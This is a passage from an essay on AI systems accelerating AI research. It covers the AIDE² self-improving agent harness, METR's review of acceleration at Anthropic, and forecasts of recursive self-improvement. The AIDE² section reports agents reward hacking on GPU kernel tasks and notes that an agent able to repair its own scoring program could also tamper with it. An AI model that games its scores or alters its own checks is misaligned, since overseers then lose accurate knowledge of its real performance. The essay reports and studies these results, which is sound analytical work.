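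A few submissions were impressive. One project shrinks a language model by deleting some of its connections in a single pass. An agent added two rounds of retraining afterwards, which cut the shrunken model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 53 to 13. Another project trains a model to solve board puzzles by trial and error. Several agents got a perfect score by writing a program that solves the puzzles, then training the model to copy the program's moves. That was sensible, but it wouldn't help with a problem that nobody knows how to solve yet.

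The low average is easy to overinterpret. A perfect score on the text-prediction task would require predicting every word with certainty, which no person or machine can do. There is also no human score for comparison, and a good researcher with four hours and one chip might well get 0.2 too. Still, Chi and colleagues show that models from the middle of 2026 could sometimes improve a learning algorithm without help, and that they often failed to try.

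### AIDE²: eight days without people

Weco, a company that makes AI research agents, announced a system called AIDE² in July 2026. According to Noqta, Weco calls it "autoresearch on autoresearch". Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe how it works. There are two agents. The inner agent does research, which here means editing a piece of code to raise its score until a fixed budget runs out. The outer agent does research on the inner agent:

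1. It reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, and rewrites the best one.
2. The new version works on a set of tasks from three areas: training models, solving programming-contest problems and designing harnesses.
3. The system grades its solutions on data that the inner agent never sees.
4. If the grade beats the record, the new version becomes the one to rewrite next.

AIDE², like the Darwin Gödel Machine, improves only the harness and leaves the language models inside its agents unchanged. The outer agent uses Claude Opus 4.7, and the inner agent uses Gemini 3 Flash, which is cheaper and did just as well on these tasks.

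The system ran for eight days on its own. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which seven set a new record. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of the harness that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two more runs set two and four new records.

The best of 99 noisy grades will be too high, so the tests that played no part in the selection are more important. Srikanth and his colleagues used four such tests. Three involved the same general kinds of work as the original tasks, and in the fourth the agents had to improve a physics-based weather-forecasting program. The final agent equalled or beat the human-designed one on all four. The weather result is the most convincing because nothing in the selection tasks resembled that task. The final agent and an earlier version from step 47 found nearly the same improvement in every run, while the human-designed agent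 came close in at most one run out of three.

The researchers also checked for reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The agents wrote small programs to speed up individual operations on a graphics chip. The researchers then put these programs into real training runs, to see whether the speed-up survived. The percentages that they report correspond to these counts:

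| Agent | Cases of reward hacking, out of 38 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 21 | 55% |
| Version from step 47 | 15 | 39% |
| Final version, from step 85 | 12 | 32% |
| Human-designed agent | 15 | 39% |

Nobody had asked the system to reduce reward hacking, which probably fell because AIDE² grades agents on hidden data and so favors those whose solutions really work. The drop from 21 cases to 12 is fairly large, but the final version beat the human design by only three cases.

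The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and reread its entire history before each attempt. The final version switches between five styles of solution, and every five steps it tries a new style on its best result. It reads a short summary instead of the whole history, which made its prompts up to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for further attempts. If it keeps making errors, it reminds itself of the most common ones. It also repaired a scoring program that crashed whenever a single test failed. That was helpful, but an agent that can repair its own scoring program could presumably also tamper with it.

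Nobody knows which of these changes caused the improvement. One new rule, meant to avoid choosing solutions that had merely been lucky, never changed a choice. The comparison with two years of human work is also imperfect, because Weco's staff had to build a product that works for customers, while AIDE² only had to do well with one language model on a fixed budget. Even so, the system did in eight days a job that had needed skilled engineers, and it is probably the best public example of unattended improvement.

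### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

Throughout the eight-day run, the outer agent remained the one people had designed, even as the agents it worked on improved. Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted version is the starting point for the next rewrite, but the run doesn't show whether the gains would compound.

They therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They had two outer agents try to improve the agent from step 47. One was the human-designed agent, and the other was the step-47 agent itself. Each had three runs of 50 steps. If AIDE² had produced a better improver, the runs with the step-47 agent as the outer agent should have improved it more.

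The new agent's average final grade was no better than the human-designed one's, at 0.780 compared with 0.782. It reached its final level sooner, after roughly 20 steps instead of 40, but each agent had only three runs, so the researchers rightly call the result inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive. The new agent was not obviously worse at the job, so an AI produced by this process can keep the process going.

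The original run ended at 0.778, and the ignition runs averaged about 0.78 whichever agent was in charge, so the process may also have been close to the best score any harness could get from Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks at that budget. If so, the test was a poor way to compare two improvers, because even a brilliant one could not have scored much higher.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gave slightly better evidence of compounding, since its progress tapered off when the original agent had to make all the changes. But Wang and colleagues found that an agent's coding score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so we can't assume that an agent that codes better is also better at improving agents. The language model stayed fixed in all these systems, which limits how much a better harness can achieve. No published experiment has shown an AI training a better model that then trained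 an even better one without human help.

### Whether Anthropic is speeding up

Even with human researchers, a company as a whole could be improving recursively. To find out, METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main finding, that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

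METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. We can use this to estimate how much AI contributes to the pace. Call the old pace 1 and the new pace 2. AI then accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so without AI the pace would be 1.2, and AI makes progress

$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7 \text{ times}$$

as fast as it would otherwise be. If the new pace is only 1.3, the same calculation gives 1.2, and if it is 3, it gives 2.1. All of these are well below the fourfold increase in output that Anthropic's researchers reported. That is roughly what we would expect if people overestimate how much AI helps them, and if some of the extra output ends up waiting for experiments and computing power.

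The estimate is less certain than it looks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but thinks that causes other than AI probably had some influence in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers had developed the first of these models by 2024.

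Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and took no payment. The report adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

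In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the company's threshold meant to give early warning of risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

If METR is right, AI was speeding up AI progress by late 2026. That is stronger evidence than any count of lines of code, but it doesn't show that progress compounds. A new tool can double the pace of research once without raising it further, whereas recursive self-improvement requires each new generation of AI to raise the pace again. The increase in Claude's share of the work since February suggests that this may be happening, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However,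 Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that each gain in ability was still raising research productivity by less than self-sustaining acceleration would require.

### How soon AI might take over the research

Forecasters disagree mainly about whether the acceleration will continue. Suppose the pace of progress is now double what it used to be. If it stays there, progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace will take five. If the pace doubles again every year, the same progress will take a little over two.

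Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He was not surprised by METR's findings, but he was surprised that so many other people were. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's index that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

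The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, came to a similar view in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November. All its forecasters now think 2027 is the likely year for an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers, unless people deliberately slow progress considerably. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at practically everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They base this largely on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

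In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts are about different events, since an AI could replace the best AI researchers years before machines had automated everything else. But the first is close enough in subject to the AI Futures Project's forecast to compare, and Erdil's 20% is well below the project's range even though it allows an extra year.

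The short forecasts are weakest where they extrapolate Claude's share of the work. Companies presumably hand over the easiest tasks first, and the last ones may depend on judgement that AI still lacks. Limited computing power may also slow progress, since faster researchers need more experiments. Anthropic admits that its exponential curves could flatten out for either reason, though it considers this unlikely. But people who expected AI progress to stall have been wrong for the past couple of years. Even the sceptical forecast gives a one-in-five chance by 2029, which is high enough to take the possibility seriously.

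### Better AI, the same brains

AI began contributing to AI research while it was still worse than its makers at important parts of the job, and it contributes as part of a team. The parity objection, by contrast, is about a machine that has reached human level and must then make itself smarter. Progress so far is close to the simplest version of the bootstrap argument, except that AI could help before it was anyone's equal.

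Most of the improvement also goes to successors. The code Claude Mythos Preview wrote for Anthropic benefited later models, which people and Claude built together, but it did not make Mythos Preview itself any smarter. In this respect, the AI is in much the same position as the human researchers, who are also working on something that may become more capable than they are.

AIDE² comes closer to changing itself, but people could copy what it discovered. It learned to keep shorter notes, remember its common mistakes and try a different approach when it got stuck, all of which a good teacher would recommend to a student. It improved its working methods without changing its language model, much as people have improved theirs for centuries without changing their brains. So the parity objection holds up quite well for improvements to the harness.

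The comparison between AI systems and human researchers fails because developers can replace the language model in a harness with a better one, but nobody can upgrade the researchers in the same way. The leading companies replace their models every few months. Researchers at Anthropic get far more done than they did in 2024, but they would lose most of that gain without Claude. Some may be getting out of practice. One employee told colleagues in 2026 that it had been about five months since they had last written any code themselves.
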